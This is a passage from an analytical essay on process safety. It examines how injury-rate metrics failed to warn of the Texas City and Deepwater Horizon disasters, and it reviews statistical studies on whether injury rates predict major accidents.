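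1. **The tower overfilled.** Operators pumped liquid in but did not start the flow out of the bottom, so the level kept rising.
2. **The gauge gave a false reading.** The level transmitter covered only part of the tower's height. Once the liquid rose above that range, the display could no longer show how full the tower was. Operators could not check by eye either, because the sight glass, a small window for viewing the level, was also out of order. Managers had known before the start-up that both instruments were faulty.
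3. **The high-level alarm failed.** A separate switch should have triggered it. The switch had malfunctioned repeatedly, but BP had not looked for a pattern in the failures.
4. **The relief valves opened.** Operators had also overheated the liquid. The rising pressure opened the valves, which protected the tower by sending its contents to a blowdown drum.
5. **The drum overflowed.** Its tall stack was open to the air. Liquid filled the drum, rose up the stack and poured out of the top. Within a few minutes about 7,600 gallons had escaped, nearly enough to fill a tanker truck.
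6. **The vapour ignited.** The liquid evaporated into a cloud heavier than air, which spread along the ground until it reached an ignition source, probably the engine of an idling truck.

The contractors died in trailers, the closest of which was 121 feet from the drum, and the explosion injured people in trailers as far as 479 feet away. Merritt, the CSB's chair, told the House Committee on Education and Labor that a person is more likely to be hurt or killed in a trailer, which can shatter in a blast, than in the open. Staff had marked a safety analysis of where to put the trailers as complete without studying the hazard in any significant way, and nobody cleared the area before the start-up.

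BP's investigators thought many of the injured could have walked to safety if somebody had warned them. In their *Fatal Accident Investigation Report* (2005), they said it was unclear why the people who knew something was wrong had not sounded a warning. They found no evidence that anyone had knowingly put others at risk.

### What had happened before

According to PBS (2010), Amoco's staff recommended replacing the refinery's blowdown drums in 1991, and OSHA urged the same in a citation in 1992. BP's policy was to switch to a flare whenever it replaced or significantly modified such a drum. Merritt testified that BP had several opportunities to do this at Texas City, and that in at least one case it kept the drum for budgetary reasons. In her view, a flare could have prevented the accident or greatly reduced its effects. A federally required study of the unit's relief system was 13 years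 overdue on the day of the explosion.

The same drum had also released hydrocarbons or otherwise failed in eight earlier incidents. The site reported five of them as environmental releases and did not enter the other three in any BP database. It investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents.

Overfilling the tower was close to routine. The CSB examined 19 earlier start-ups and found abnormal levels or pressures in 18. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of start-ups, and in nearly half it stayed there for over an hour. Operators did not report the high levels. Managers did not check the unit's computer records, which showed them, and a system that should have alerted managers was not fully working. In a hazard review, staff had judged that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario.

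Managers did not need to know which tower would explode to act on the drum, which staff and a regulator had singled out more than a decade earlier, or to ask why operators kept filling a tower beyond the point where anyone could tell how full it was. They could not have known that this tower would be the one to explode. A refinery with 607 leaks in a year produces many warnings that are not followed by a disaster, and the important ones are easier to identify afterwards.

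None of this could affect the injury rate unless somebody got hurt. If 2% of hydrocarbon releases ignite, Nibarger's rough figure, eight releases will all pass without a fire about 85% of the time. Without a fire, the injury rate over those years would be the same whether operators overfilled the tower at every start-up or at none. BP could have seen the difference by calculating the share of start-ups in which the level went off the scale, and it already had the data.

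The contractors' deaths are also missing from the federal government's annual tally for the refining industry, according to The Texas Tribune.

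## Injury records and the Deepwater Horizon blowout, 2007 to 2016

After Texas City, BP drew up a safety management system for the whole company, including its drilling business. The framework it issued in 2008 had the goals of "no accidents, no harm to people, and no damage to the environment". According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), BP introduced the system too slowly to benefit the Macondo well, which it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico in early 2010, and did not carry out its process for assessing major accident risks there.

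One likely reason is that much of the outside pressure on BP concerned refining. Baker and colleagues had examined only BP's American refineries and addressed their recommendations to those. Another is that Transocean, the world's largest offshore drilling contractor, owned the Deepwater Horizon and employed most of its crew, while BP owned the well and planned the work. BP was supposed to extend its new system to hired rigs through contracts and joint safety documents, but it never did.

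In May 2008 BP's drilling leaders saw a presentation that proposed dividing responsibility for each major hazard and barrier between BP and its contractors. BP did not follow up on the proposal. The document that linked BP's safety rules with Transocean's covered only six subjects, all in personal safety, such as the height at which workers needed protection against falls. It did not cover loss of well control, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012), which summarised the investigators' early findings for a public hearing.

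### The injury records

The Deepwater Horizon had reportedly gone seven years without a lost-time injury. If 100 people on board each worked 12 hours a day, they would have worked about 3 million hours in that time. In October 2009 Transocean's company-wide rate for injuries that kept someone from working the next shift was 0.39 per 200,000 hours worked. At that rate, the rig would have had about six such injuries, and the chance of having none would have been roughly 1 in 400. The record was therefore probably not luck, and either the crew avoided injuries unusually well or the rig kept an unusual share of injured people at work.

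Transocean's recordable injury rate fell from 0.86 in 2008 to 0.77 in 2009, although four of its employees died in 2009. BP also reported low injury rates in the Gulf of Mexico in 2009, and no deaths. Its own employees had a lost-time rate of zero and a recordable rate of 0.9, and its contractors had a lost-time rate of 0.1 and a recordable rate of 0.54.

### How the well blew out

Oil and gas deep underground are under high pressure and can escape through a well. Drillers hold them back with mud, a dense fluid that fills the hole and presses against the rock. If the pressure in the rock exceeds the pressure of the mud, oil or gas enters the well, which drillers call a kick. A crew that notices a kick early can close the well and bring it back under control. If nobody notices, the gas expands as it rises and drives the mud out of the well, and the kick becomes a blowout.

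By 20 April 2010 the crew had finished drilling and was preparing to leave the well. To do this, they had to replace the mud in the upper part with seawater, which is much lighter. Cement at the bottom of the well was supposed to keep the oil and gas out once the mud was gone. If the cement leaked and the crew noticed oil and gas entering the well in time, they could still close the blowout preventer, a stack of heavy valves on the sea floor.

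The cement failed first. According to Human Factors 101's *Macondo (Deepwater Horizon)*, the mix was not good enough, and the companies skipped an independent evaluation because they assumed the job had succeeded. Valves near the bottom of the well had probably also failed to seal. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) found that there was evidence of this before the blowout but nobody acted on it.

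The crew then ran a negative pressure test, lowering the pressure inside the well to see whether anything flowed in. If the cement is sound, the pressure stays low. Readings from two pipes should have matched but did not, probably because a thick fluid had plugged one of them. BP and Transocean had no written procedure for the test or written limits for passing it, and their staff on the rig judged it a success.

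At 8:02 pm the crew began replacing the mud with seawater. By BP's estimate, oil and gas began entering the well at 8:52, and mud spilled on to the rig floor at 9:40. Hopkins (2011), in *The Failure of Monitoring Prior to Blowout*, a working paper for the CSB, explains why nobody recognised this inflow, called a kick, in those 48 minutes. The most reliable sign of a kick is that more fluid comes out of the well than goes in. But for part of that time the crew was emptying another tank into the pit that received fluid from the well, so a rising level in the pit was no longer a reliable sign of a kick. At about 9:10 they began sending the returning fluid straight overboard, so it bypassed both the pit and the flow meter used by the mudlogger, a contractor whose job was to monitor the well. The mudlogger had both instruments working for only a couple of the 48 minutes.

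Fluid still passed through a separate meter that Transocean's drillers had, but from 9:17 they were also trying to repair a damaged pump. They died in the explosion, so nobody knows what they saw. When the mud came up, the crew routed it to a separator on the rig instead of over the side, which kept the gas close to people and ignition sources. The blowout preventer then failed to seal the well. The explosions and fire killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days.

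### The executives' visit

About seven hours before the blowout, four executives, two from BP and two from Transocean, arrived on the rig by helicopter for a "management visibility tour". They had come partly to congratulate the crew on its injury record and partly to pass on lessons from an accident that had injured a worker on another rig. They talked about hand injuries and working at height.

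In *Management Walk-Arounds*, Hopkins, the sociologist who had studied Longford, used testimony from the official inquiry to reconstruct the visit. A major purpose of the tour was to emphasise safety, yet he found that the visitors paid almost no attention to the safety-critical work around them. All four had the necessary knowledge, since they had worked as drilling engineers or rig managers.

Hopkins's paper on monitoring describes how the crew pumped mud from the well directly to a supply ship for nearly four hours that afternoon. Because the mud did not go through the pit, the mudlogger on duty could not properly compare what was going into the well with what was coming out. She raised this at a meeting at the start of her shift, and her colleagues effectively dismissed it. One of the visiting executives, a very experienced driller, stopped to chat with a worker who was transferring the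 mud. He asked what immediate risks the job posed to that worker, but not whether the crew should be doing it while somebody was trying to monitor the well.

Hopkins believes that the visitors would "almost certainly" have recognised the warning signs and stopped work if they had concentrated on the well. This is probably too confident. An expert who later analysed the flow and pressure data from the final hour thought the data did not unequivocally show a kick, and was not sure of doing any better than the mudlogger. The visitors had a better chance of catching the problem at the pressure test, where the two readings plainly differed. Even then, they would have had to question the judgement of the people running the test, some of whom had more recent experience of the well than they did.

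### Earlier warnings

In March 2010, a little over a month before the blowout, the Deepwater Horizon's crew was slow to respond to a kick. BP investigated and discussed the findings informally with Transocean, but the CSB found no sign that Transocean had changed anything as a result. The kick injured nobody, so it did not affect the rig's injury record.

Transocean had an even closer warning from another rig. On 23 December 2009, the crew of the Sedco 711 was finishing a well for Shell in the North Sea. They had carried out a negative pressure test, judged it a success and begun replacing mud with seawater. They then apparently stopped monitoring the well, and mud overflowed onto the rig floor. Nothing ignited, and the blowout preventer worked.

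Transocean drew the right lesson from the Sedco 711 incident. It prepared a presentation warning that "tested barriers can fail", and on 14 April 2010 it wrote to its North Sea crews, telling them not to become complacent after a successful test. Apparently neither document went to the Deepwater Horizon, where the crew made much the same mistake six days later. A Transocean executive responsible for the rig did not hear about the Sedco 711 incident until some time after the blowout. The company had also issued an advisory in 2001, after a similar failure, about monitoring wells in this situation.

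Transocean required everyone on its rigs to fill in a card each day describing something safe or unsafe that they had seen a colleague do. In a review of the Deepwater Horizon's safety culture, which the consultancy Lloyd's Register presented on 16 March 2010, workers said that they hesitated to write cards because they feared discipline or reprisals. They also said that the daily quota produced so many pointless observations that real concerns got less attention. Safety meetings focused more on the number of cards than on their content. Some workers later told the CSB that they had seen people lose their jobs over a card.

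Like the 48,000 observations at Texas City, the cards were limited to what workers could see. One crew member recalled a colleague writing a card about him for not wearing safety glasses, but workers on deck could not see whether cement several kilometres below was holding.

BP and Transocean changed the plan for temporarily abandoning the well five times in the week before the blowout, and the CSB found no record of a formal hazard assessment for those changes. Transocean tracked overdue maintenance, according to a 2009 Lloyd's Register review, but did not use it to calculate executives' bonuses. BP's 2009 report on its Gulf operations included a line for overdue inspections and tests but gave no number.

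### Transocean's "best year"

On 1 April 2011, Transocean told its shareholders that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history", while acknowledging the "tragic loss of life" in the same passage. Transocean based this claim on two measures, which it explained in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator that oversees what companies tell investors (Transocean, 2011).

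| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordable injury rate | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Potential severity rate | 43.5* | 41.5 | 35.4 |
| Deaths of Transocean employees | 2 | 4 | 9 |

*Recalculated by the method Transocean used from 2009. The company originally reported 34.0.

Transocean invented the potential severity rate, which was better than an injury rate in one respect because it counted the harm an incident could have done. Managers scored each incident from 1 point for a potential injury needing minor first aid to 30 for a potential death. A heavy tool that fell from a height and missed everyone could therefore score 30 points. The rate was the total points per 200,000 hours worked. But 30 was the maximum score for an incident, so one that could have killed everybody on a rig scored the same as one that could have killed a single worker.

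Both rates fell in 2010 despite the blowout because Transocean was so large. Its workforce logged 40.4 million hours that year. Unlike the official US rate, Transocean's recordable rate included deaths, but the deaths of nine of its workers on the rig added only about 0.04. The other two people who died there worked for other companies. Transocean assigned 7,133 severity points to its incidents that year. Even if it scored each of the nine deaths separately, they accounted for 270 points, or less than 4%. Small improvements across about 130 other rigs could easily outweigh the accident's effect on both rates.

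Safety determined a quarter of executives' bonuses for 2010, split equally between the recordable rate and the severity rate. The recordable rate narrowly missed its target of 0.73, which earned executives 95% of the target payment for that measure. The severity rate beat its target of 38.0, which earned them 135%. The formula alone would have given executives 115% of their target bonus for safety.

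The board's pay committee cut the payment for the recordable rate to zero because of the deaths, as Steven Newman, the chief executive, had recommended. It left the payment for the severity rate unchanged, so executives still received 67% of their target for safety. Overall they received 45% of their target bonuses, and more than a third of that came from the safety component. Newman's target bonus equaled his $900,000 salary. For a full year, 45% would be about $400,000, including about $150,000 for safety.

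The committee had been stricter in the two previous years. In 2008, when two employees died, it paid no bonuses for safety. In 2009, after four deaths in different parts of the world, it cancelled executives' bonuses altogether. It could have done the same in 2010 but reduced bonuses by less, so the payments were partly the committee's choice and not only a result of the formula.

Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, called the statement the corporate public relations blunder of the year and Transocean's apology empty. Within days the executives promised their safety bonuses to the victims' families, which added $250,000 to a memorial fund, according to SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim's Families* (2011). SEC staff asked the company to explain the basis for its "best year" claim, as correspondence from Transocean (2011) shows, and it agreed to expand the account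 in its annual report.

Transocean correctly calculated that 2010 was better than either of the previous two years by the two measures it had chosen. It could have attracted much less criticism by describing the result as its lowest recordable injury rate, but it called 2010 the best year for "safety performance" and paid its executives on that basis.

### What the companies and the regulator measured

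The CSB investigated what BP and Transocean measured before the blowout, presenting early findings at a hearing in July 2012 and its full analysis in 2016. Its main conclusion was that both companies, the industry's trade associations and the federal regulator had judged offshore safety largely by injuries and deaths, and that none of them had effectively learned the lesson of Texas City.

BP had made some progress since 2005. Its 2009 report for managers in the Gulf counted oil spills, releases of flammable gas, and losses of containment. It recorded 26 losses of containment in BP's own operations and 2 among contractors. Contractors do most of the front-line work in deepwater drilling, so 2 looks low, though drilling may offer fewer chances for a leak than production does.

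The report was much weaker on the condition of barriers. BP had included three leading indicators for it, all of them blank: overdue inspections and tests, completed assessments of major accident risk, and completed actions from those assessments. The report had no line for kicks, although Transocean compiled annual statistics on them. Of the 11 "high potential" incidents BP listed, only one concerned process safety.

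A quarterly report for senior executives and the board covered BP's exploration and production business worldwide. The CSB found that the report contained no targets and did not show the state of barriers. BP also collected several measures that it did not include in employees' performance contracts. The contracts of people at various levels connected with Macondo included injury rates, and their other safety goals were mostly about compliance, such as completing training.

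A former vice president of drilling described "incredible pressure" to reduce costs in 2008 and 2009, but told the CSB of efforts to keep leaders from passing it on to the BP staff who supervised work on the rigs. The vice president at the time of the blowout had specific cost targets, which helped cut the 2009 operating budget by about 10%, but no goals for process safety.

Transocean's goals for 2009 covered deaths, injuries, potential severity, dropped objects and major losses of containment. By October it was meeting only the last goal, with 18 major losses against a limit of 25. When its auditors examined the Deepwater Horizon that year, the health and safety indicators they noted were two injury rates. A 2004 study of major hazards on the rig produced 27 recommendations, nearly all about personal safety. None dealt with a blowout or with gas entering the riser, the pipe between the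 well and the rig.

In September 2009 Newman wrote to senior managers: "I am not convinced at all that we have the right leading indicators." He said the ones the company used were just different counts of incidents and had nothing to do with preventing accidents. He suggested asking each rig manager how many jobs had started without a discussion of the hazards. He expected the rig managers to answer zero, and then wanted to ask how they knew. The company's bonus formula for 2010 still relied on two incident rates, although Newman had by then become chief executive.

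The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, also focused on personal safety in its award criteria. It had given BP and Transocean a total of 15 safety awards, and BP was a finalist for another at the time of the blowout.

Cheryl MacKenzie, who led the CSB's investigation, saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City, where contractors had just returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record when the refinery exploded. The CSB's 2016 report listed further cases, including an explosion on 2 April 2010, less than three weeks before the blowout, that killed seven workers at Tesoro's refinery in Anacortes, Washington. A few weeks before the explosion, the refinery had won a national safety award from a trade association that judged candidates by their injury records.

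These coincidences are weak evidence that low injury rates contribute to disasters. The CSB chose the cases because an accident had happened. If hundreds of sites have low injury rates and hold regular celebrations, some will have an explosion soon after a celebration by chance.

### How much did the injury rate matter?

The blowout can be explained without mentioning injury rates. An official investigation named the failure of the cement as the "central cause", according to PBS's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Report Fingers BP's Safety Lapses*. It also found that BP's decisions to save money or time without considering what might go wrong were among the contributing causes. The National Academy of Engineering blamed "multiple flawed decisions" and a deficient approach to safety as a system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Safety seemed to be an afterthought before the BP oil spill* (2011).

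The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the presidential inquiry, likewise described a series of missteps and oversights and "an overall failure of management". It distinguished occupational safety from process safety, as Baker and colleagues had, but put much of the blame on particular decisions. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported that many of these decisions saved the companies time and money, and that officials made them without fully appreciating the risks. The Commission also thought the failures raised doubts about safety across the industry. The American Petroleum Institute objected that a single accident could not show this.

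Hopkins, who connects the blowout with a focus on personal safety, also gives other reasons for the poor monitoring that night. The crew was in a hurry because tank cleaners were due at midnight and the rig had another assignment. BP's drilling group aimed to cut costs by 7%, and bonuses at both companies rewarded speed. Above all, the crew thought the job was over. Engineers had declared the cement a success and BP's representative had declared the test a success, so close monitoring seemed unnecessary, a conclusion the crew could have reached without any focus on injury rates.

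The CSB replies that good process safety indicators "might have revealed" many of the weaknesses in advance, which is more convincing for some weaknesses than for others. If Transocean had measured how quickly its crews responded to kicks, it might have found a problem across several rigs and retrained people. But BP had already investigated the slow response in March, and Transocean already knew about the Sedco 711. Both failed to use what they knew or pass it on. The five changes of plan all came within a week, too fast for a quarterly report to catch, and no indicator would have substituted for a competent check of the cement.

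Donald Winter, who chaired the National Academy's inquiry, told Insurance Journal (2012) that reducing lost time and making sure workers wear the right boots "doesn't have much to do with system safety". If he is right, the rig's good injury record over seven years gave BP and Transocean almost no information about the risk of a blowout. Even so, the companies might not have managed that risk better if they had ignored the injury rate. They may have relied on injury rates because they were already paying too little attention to major hazards, which would make the choice of measure more a symptom than a cause. Transocean also used the same measures and bonus formula across its whole fleet, so they cannot explain why this rig had a blowout and the others did not.

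The evidence that the injury rate influenced decisions is much weaker for Deepwater Horizon than for Texas City. A BP vice president said that improving injury rates had kept executives from intervening further at the Texas City plant, which had been deteriorating for years. The fatal decisions at Macondo took days or hours, and the investigators had no comparable testimony about any of them. Their evidence concerns what the companies rewarded and discussed, including what four executives asked about on the afternoon of 20 April. This evidence makes it plausible that the injury rate drew attention away from the well, but the cement would have failed even if the executives had not been celebrating the rig's injury record.

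## Statistical tests of whether injury rates predict major accidents

The Texas City refinery, the Deepwater Horizon and the Longford gas plant all had good injury records, but a list of disasters cannot show how often a low injury rate precedes one. Measuring that requires counting the sites with low rates that never had a disaster, as well as the sites with high rates.

A list of disasters at plants with good injury records can easily mislead when good records are common. In 2004, 56% of the plants that reported to the American refiners' trade association had no lost-workday incidents. If injuries and explosions were unrelated, about 56% of explosions would happen at plants with a clean record. If plants with a clean record were instead half as likely to explode as the others, they would still have about 39% of the explosions, because there are so many of them. Somebody who looked only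 at ten explosions would then find about four at plants with clean records, and might conclude that injury records don't help predict explosions, even though those plants had half the risk.

### What one site can learn from its own record

Suppose a refinery cuts its recordable injuries from 30 a year to 20 while the risk of a major accident doubles from one in 50 years to one in 25. If major accidents happen at random, the chance of having none in five years falls only from about 90% (e^(−5/50)) to 82% (e^(−5/25)). A manager who initially thought the risk was equally likely to have doubled or stayed the same should, after five years without a major accident, still put the chance that it had doubled at about 48%. The refinery would need about 115 years without a major accident before the evidence favoured the lower risk by ten to one.

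Over the same five years the refinery has about 100 injuries instead of 150, and chance alone would produce a drop that large well under 1% of the time.

The risk of a major accident is much easier to measure across many sites. A thousand refineries would have about 100 major accidents in five years at the old risk and 200 at the new one, an obvious difference. Researchers have therefore looked for industries where they can compare injuries and severe accidents at hundreds or thousands of sites.

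### Chemical plants

*Linking OII and RMP data* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues, 2008) is the most relevant comparison for refineries. It combined two sets of federal records for 1996 to 2000. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collected accident histories from sites that stored large amounts of any of 140 toxic or flammable substances, and OSHA collected injury records. The researchers could match 1,086 sites.

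The study covered two kinds of chemical accident. At 95 sites, an accident had injured somebody. At 53 sites, an accident had killed somebody, caused at least $100,000 of damage, harmed the environment, or made people evacuate or shelter indoors. The average injury rate at those 53 sites was 2.62 per 100 full-time workers per year, 24% lower than the 3.46 at the other sites.

This doesn't mean that injuries prevent explosions. Poultry processors have many injuries but usually keep few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries and a lot of dangerous chemicals. To allow for this, Elliott and colleagues gave each site a hazard score:

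Total hazard = the sum, over all listed chemicals on the site, of log₂(largest amount stored ÷ EPA's reporting threshold)

More dangerous chemicals have lower thresholds. A site that stores one chemical at 8 times its threshold scores 3, and doubling the amount adds 1. Sites with higher scores tended to have lower injury rates (a correlation of −0.44).

Once the researchers compared sites with similar scores, they found no statistically significant link between injury rates and either kind of accident. Sites with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers seemed to have more accidents that hurt people, but this could have been chance. The researchers concluded that a low injury rate is not good evidence of a low accident risk, and found only limited support for treating a high rate as a warning sign. At Texas City, BP had taken a low rate as reassurance that the accident risk was low.

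With only 53 sites, the study could easily have missed a moderate link. If the half of the sites with higher injury rates had twice as many serious accidents as the other half, a simple comparison of 53 cases, ignoring the adjustment for hazard, would detect the difference about 70% of the time. If they had 30% more accidents, it would detect the difference less than 20% of the time.

Most of the accidents were also far smaller than the Texas City disaster. Only about three of the matched sites had a fatal accident, and the threshold for property damage was one three-hundredth of the cost of the 2004 furnace fire at Texas City. The researchers compared injuries and accidents over the same five years, so they did not test whether injuries in one year predict accidents in a later year.

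### Mines

Data on American mines allow that test. Mines must report deaths, injuries and certain dangerous events in which nobody is hurt, such as roof falls, explosions and floods, to a federal regulator. Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. They found 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year, and checked whether the mine's injuries in the previous year had predicted the deaths. Yorio, Haas and colleagues (2020), in *Lagging or leading?*, did a similar analysis of 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, with 413 such cases.

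The table gives their results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1.10 means that each additional event in one year is associated with 10% higher odds of a fatal accident in the next, and a ratio of 1 means no association.

| Event in the previous year | 2018 study, no adjustment | 2018 study, adjusted for hours worked and the other events | 2020 study, adjusted for hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | Not significant |
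| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01* | 1.02 |
| Other recordable injury | 1.19 | 1.01* | 1.04 |
| Dangerous event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

*Not statistically significant.

The unadjusted figures mostly reflect mine size. A mine with 1,000 workers will usually have more injuries and more deaths than a mine with 10, even if both are equally safe. The links between injuries and deaths are much weaker after adjusting for hours worked.

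The two studies reached different results for ordinary injuries, probably because the injuries were modeled differently. In 2018 the researchers put all four kinds of event into one model, and neither lost-time injuries nor other recordable injuries were significant. Mines with many of one tend to have many of the other, so their effects are hard to separate in a single model. In 2020 the researchers tested each kind of event separately, and both kinds of injury were significant. The studies also share seven years of data, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

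If the 2020 result for lost-time injuries is right, a mine with ten fewer of these injuries would have about 18% lower odds of a fatal accident the next year. That difference is small compared with a doubling of the risk. The result is also a correlation, so preventing ten injuries would not necessarily lower the odds by 18%.

Yorio and Moore got a stronger result when they counted the days injured people lost or spent on restricted work. After they adjusted for hours worked, mines with more than 100 such days in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a fatal accident the next year, compared with mines that had none. Mines with 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds, and mines with 1 to 16 days did not differ significantly from those with none. This suggests that the severity of injuries predicts fatal accidents better than their number does. But the researchers chose these groups after trying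 several ways of dividing the data, which tends to make a pattern look clearer than it is.

Dangerous events that injured no one predicted deaths in both studies. About three-quarters of these events in the 2018 data were falls of rock from a mine's roof or working face. Many could have killed someone standing underneath, so these events are more like a gas leak at a refinery than a minor injury such as a cut finger.

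*Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the same data by cause. Handling materials caused 34% of lost-time injuries (those with lost or restricted days) but was not among the ten leading causes of death. Halving these injuries would cut lost-time injuries by about 17% without addressing any of those ten causes. Some other causes were common in both deaths and injuries. For example, powered haulage, which includes trucks and conveyors, caused 29% of deaths and 10% of lost-time injuries.

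The main limitation of both studies as tests of whether injuries predict disasters is that they counted every fatal year the same, however many people died. The 2010 Upper Big Branch mine explosion killed 29 miners but counted once. In the 2018 data, 87% of the deaths happened one at a time, so they mainly tested whether injuries predict single deaths.

### Construction companies and chance

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020) were much more negative about recordable injury rates in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*. They analysed 15 years of monthly injuries, deaths and hours from ten construction companies and reported that changes in the rate were 96–98% random. They needed at least 100 months of data to predict a company's future rate reasonably well, and found no association between the rate and deaths.

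The paper reports that the data covered 3.26 trillion hours of work, which can't be right because the ten companies would have needed about 11 million full-time workers each. If the real figure was 3.26 billion, they would have averaged about 11,000 each, which is plausible. More seriously, the paper does not report the number of deaths. If there were few, the researchers could have missed a real link, so readers cannot tell how much the negative result means without that number.

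Their point about chance does not depend on the missing number. They treat the number of injuries as a random count and calculate the range of underlying rates that could plausibly have produced it. For x injuries, their 95% interval is approximately:

x + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(x + 0.96)

The interval for 30 injuries runs from 21 to 43, and the interval for 20 injuries runs from 13 to 31. The example refinery's fall from 30 injuries to 20 could therefore be chance if it lasted only one year, although five years at the lower level would be convincing evidence of a real decline. A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time workers for a year, to measure a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05.

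Even Transocean was too small to measure its injury rate with the precision it relied on. Its 2010 recordable rate of 0.74 was based on about 150 injuries in 40.4 million hours, which gives an interval of roughly 0.63 to 0.87. That interval includes both the previous year's rate of 0.77 and the bonus target of 0.73 that its executives narrowly missed.

Hallowell and colleagues concluded that companies that use the injury rate to judge performance are probably rewarding luck. This is convincing for changes over a month or a year, but the rate could still be informative over longer periods, because random variation averages out as more data accumulate.

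### Testing the triangle in Chile

If the accident triangle is right, the proportions of minor, serious and fatal accidents should stay the same when a company's total number of accidents falls. Marshall, Hirmas and Singer (2018), in *Heinrich's pyramid and occupational safety*, tested this with 28 months of data from more than 50,000 companies in Chile. They estimated each company's accident rate with one statistical model and the proportions of minor, serious and fatal accidents with another.

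The proportions did change, so strictly speaking the triangle was wrong. But with so many companies, a statistical test can detect differences too small to matter to a company's managers. The changes were so small that Marshall and colleagues considered the triangle valid for practical purposes, and they recommended minor accidents as a useful signal of a company's overall safety.

This is the most favorable result for the triangle, but it concerns ordinary workplace accidents. Few companies operate towers of flammable liquid, so the triangle could fit 50,000 companies overall and still fail at those few.

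National figures from the United States seem to contradict the Chilean result, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. According to EHS Today's *New Campbell Institute Report Reinvents Safety Triangle*, the recordable rate fell from 8.5 in 1993 to 3.0 in 2016, while deaths at work in 2016 reached an eight-year high of 5,190. An eight-year high does not show how deaths changed between 1993 and 2008. The death figure is also a count, which can rise because more people are working, while the injury figure is a rate.

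### Why the results differ

The findings disagree partly because the researchers asked different questions. Hallowell and colleagues looked at changes in each company's rate over time, which are mostly due to chance over short periods. The mine studies also compared thousands of mines with each other, so they could detect lasting differences between safe and dangerous mines. An injury rate might therefore help an insurer choose between mines over many years but be useless for judging a manager on last quarter's results.

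Differences in hazard also explain part of the difference between the mine and chemical results. The mine studies adjusted for hours worked but not for the type of mine, and nearly half of the mines produced sand and gravel. An underground coal mine is more dangerous than a gravel pit, so one would expect it to have more injuries and more deaths per hour worked. Some of the link between injuries and deaths may therefore reflect only the type of mine. Among the chemical sites, hazard had the opposite effect, because the sites with the most dangerous chemicals had the fewest injuries. When Elliott and colleagues adjusted for hazard, sites with high injury rates no longer appeared to have fewer accidents.

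The severe accidents in these studies also differed from explosions and blowouts. A truck running over and killing a miner has more in common with a truck breaking a miner's leg than with an explosion. None of these studies included enough explosions or blowouts to test directly whether a low injury rate makes a disaster that kills ten or more people less likely.

### The case for a common cause

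People who believe in the common-cause hypothesis can reasonably reply that they would expect weak results even if it were true, because noisy injury rates and the rarity of major accidents make a real link harder to detect. Suppose well-run refineries have 20 injuries a year and a major accident every 50 years, while badly run ones of the same size have 40 injuries a year and a major accident every 25 years. The injury rate would then be very useful, since a year or two of data would usually be enough to tell the two groups apart. But a study with a few dozen accidents, some unreported injuries and an imperfect measure of hazard might not find the link.

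There is also evidence that management affects injuries. Elliott and colleagues describe a survey by Carder and Ragan that measured factors such as managers' commitment to safety, the quality of supervision and worker involvement. At 12 sites owned by one company, the survey scores were closely related to injury rates over three years. Good supervisors and well-trained workers probably help prevent leaks and fires too.

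Yorio and colleagues describe a study in which Kongsvik and others surveyed workers on 28 offshore oil and gas installations. Workers' views of how seriously their installation took safety predicted incidents over the following year. But incidents in the year before the survey also predicted those views, so some workers may have thought poorly of their installation's safety because of a recent incident.

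But managers have a financial reason to put more effort into personal safety than into process safety. Elliott and colleagues point out that a company that prevents injuries pays less in workers' compensation soon afterwards, whereas the savings from preventing process accidents are less certain and come much later. Texas City fits this pattern, since it had a large programme for observing workers but many overdue inspections.

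Studies of individual accidents disagree on whether minor and severe accidents have the same causes. Yorio and Moore cite one study that found different causes and another, of British railways, that found similar ones. Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle* summarises a way to reconcile such results, proposed by the safety researcher Andrew Hale. Hale rejected the general claim that minor and major incidents have the same causes, and advised companies to work out which sequences of events could end in disaster and concentrate on incidents in those sequences.

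On this view, a small leak from a corroded pipe is a good warning of a large one, but a sprained ankle is not. The mine data fit this fairly well. Roof falls that hurt nobody could have killed people, and such events predicted deaths in both studies.

### Uninformative, weakly informative or misleading

Critics of injury rates make at least three claims, and some are much better supported than others. One is that injury rates are of no use in predicting severe accidents. For deaths that happen one at a time, this is probably too strong, given the results from mines and from Chile. For explosions and blowouts, it could be true or nearly true, but the chemical study was too small to rule out a modest link.

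A more defensible claim is that the injury rate is weakly informative. A very high rate is a reason to look closely at a site, since it probably means something is wrong with how people work there. A low rate is a much weaker reason for reassurance, particularly at a plant with dangerous chemicals, where low rates are common.

The third claim is that the rate becomes misleading once a company rewards people for lowering it. This can be true even if the rate was informative before. If 30 people are hurt at a refinery each year and managers get a bonus for reducing the number to 20, they can reach the same reported rate by preventing ten injuries, persuading ten people not to report theirs, or having ten people treated with first aid only, so that their injuries don't count.

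SHP's *Safety Metrics* says that under-reporting and misclassified severity make both lost-time and recordable injury rates unreliable, and that basing managers' incentives on these rates is misguided. Texas City's safety plan had listed unreported incidents as a key risk. Neither source shows how many injuries people hide because of a bonus. To measure that, researchers would need an independent count of injuries, for example from medical records, before and after a company introduced a bonus.

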